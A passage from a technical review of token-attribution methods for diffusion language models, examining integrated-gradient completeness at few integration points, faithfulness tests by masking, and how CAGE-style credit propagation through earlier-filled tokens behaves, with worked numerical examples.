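The reported checks test the code. With 1,000 points along the path, the credit matched the measured change in score to within 0.8% in all 72 combinations of layer and step tested, all from a single run. But the analyses used only 12 points, and the reported completeness tests start at 200. Theory predicts that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ when the number of points, $m$, is large. If that rate held down to 12 points, the worst combination would be off by about 66%, though most would be much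 closer. Publishing the error at 12 points would show how large it actually is.

Nguyen's results also suggest that 12 points may be too few for larger models. In the base version of Steerling-8B, integrated gradients failed to account for 26% of the change in score with 128 points and 18% with 256. That experiment used a baseline of zeros, so it measures the precision of the integral and doesn't test the argument for using masks as the baseline.

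Whether an attribution is complete does not determine how well it ranks tokens. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of credit in OLMoE, the score fell faster than with random orders for 91% of targets. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to success on this test. Nguyen did not run the test on the diffusion model.

Piskorz and colleagues' results show why such tests matter for LLaDA and Dream. Both models answered best when the relevant examples were near the question. But when the researchers measured how sensitive the answer's logit was to each example, they found large gradients at both ends of the prompt. The distant examples could move the logit, but the models made poor use of them. The researchers used plain gradients without a baseline, so integrated gradients might do better.

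A suitable test of DLIG would mask the highest-scoring prompt words at step $t$ and recompute $F_t$ with $X_t$ unchanged. Masking the same number of random words would control for the mask fraction. If the sampler generated a new answer instead, the test would measure the words' effect on generation, which differs from the quantity DLIG attributes to them.

### Passing credit back through earlier tokens

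To explain an output token by the prompt alone, a researcher has to decide what to do with the credit assigned to earlier output tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025) pass that credit back to the prompt in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They built their method, CAGE, for autoregressive models, but the arithmetic also works for a masked diffusion model if the unmasking order is known.

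Suppose a prompt has two tokens, P1 and P2, and the sampler fills B and then C. When the sampler fills C, its score is 5.0, of which 1.0 comes from P1, 1.0 from P2 and 3.0 from B. When the sampler filled B, 80% of the credit went to P1 and 20% to P2. Passing B's credit back gives

$$\text{P1: } 1.0 + 0.8 \times 3.0 = 3.4, \qquad \text{P2: } 1.0 + 0.2 \times 3.0 = 1.6.$$

Looking only at the direct credit would suggest that P1 and P2 mattered equally.

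If the sampler had filled C before B, B would still have been a mask and could have received no credit for C. All the credit for C would have gone directly to P1 and P2, and C might later have received some of the credit for B. If the sampler had filled both in one step, neither could have received credit for the other. The finished text could be identical in all three cases.

For longer chains, let $A_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s credit that goes directly to token $j$, with zeros in the rows of the prompt tokens. Adding the routes of every length gives

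$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum ends because credit always goes to tokens that were visible earlier. In an autoregressive model, those are the tokens to the left, but in a diffusion model the researcher has to order the answer's tokens by the denoising step that filled them. If the sampler can remask, the researcher needs a separate entry for each time it fills a position.

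Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by deleting prompt sentences in order of credit and measuring how quickly the original output became improbable. In all 80 comparisons in the main text, passing credit back gave a better ranking than direct credit alone, so it seems to help rank prompt sentences in autoregressive models. None of these tests involved a diffusion model or a changing token order.

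The exact amounts still depend on convention. CAGE sets negative credit to zero and rescales the rest, because negative values can make long chains unstable. Suppose C's score of 5.0 had instead consisted of 2.0 from P1, −1.0 from P2 and 4.0 from B. Passing back the original values gives P2 a total of −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. Under CAGE's rule, P1 and B keep shares of one-third and two-thirds, and P2 gets about +0.7 through B, so a token that slightly opposed C appears to support it.

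Multiplying shares also assumes that P1 and P2 each supplied a fraction of B, although the sampler writes either B or another word. In the first example, suppose that without the prompt B's logit is 2 below its closest rival's. P1 adds 4 to the difference and P2 adds 1, so the shares are still 80% and 20%, and B ends up ahead by 3. Masking P2 leaves B ahead by 2, so the sampler still writes B and C loses nothing through B, yet the chain gives P2 0.6 for its effect on B. Masking P1 leaves B behind by 1, so the sampler writes the rival. If the rival contributes 1.0 to C where B contributed 3.0, the loss is 2.0, but the chain gives P1 2.4.

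The chain leaves out the sampler's choice of position. P2 might have made the model confident enough about B for the sampler to fill it before C. Masking P2 could then reverse the order and remove the full 3.0 that B contributes to C, five times what the chain attributes to P2 through B. Gradients don't capture this change in order, for the same reason that they stop at the sampler in path patching. To measure P2's effect on C rather than its share of the credit, a researcher has to mask P2 and rerun the sampler, once with the original order and once with the order free to change.
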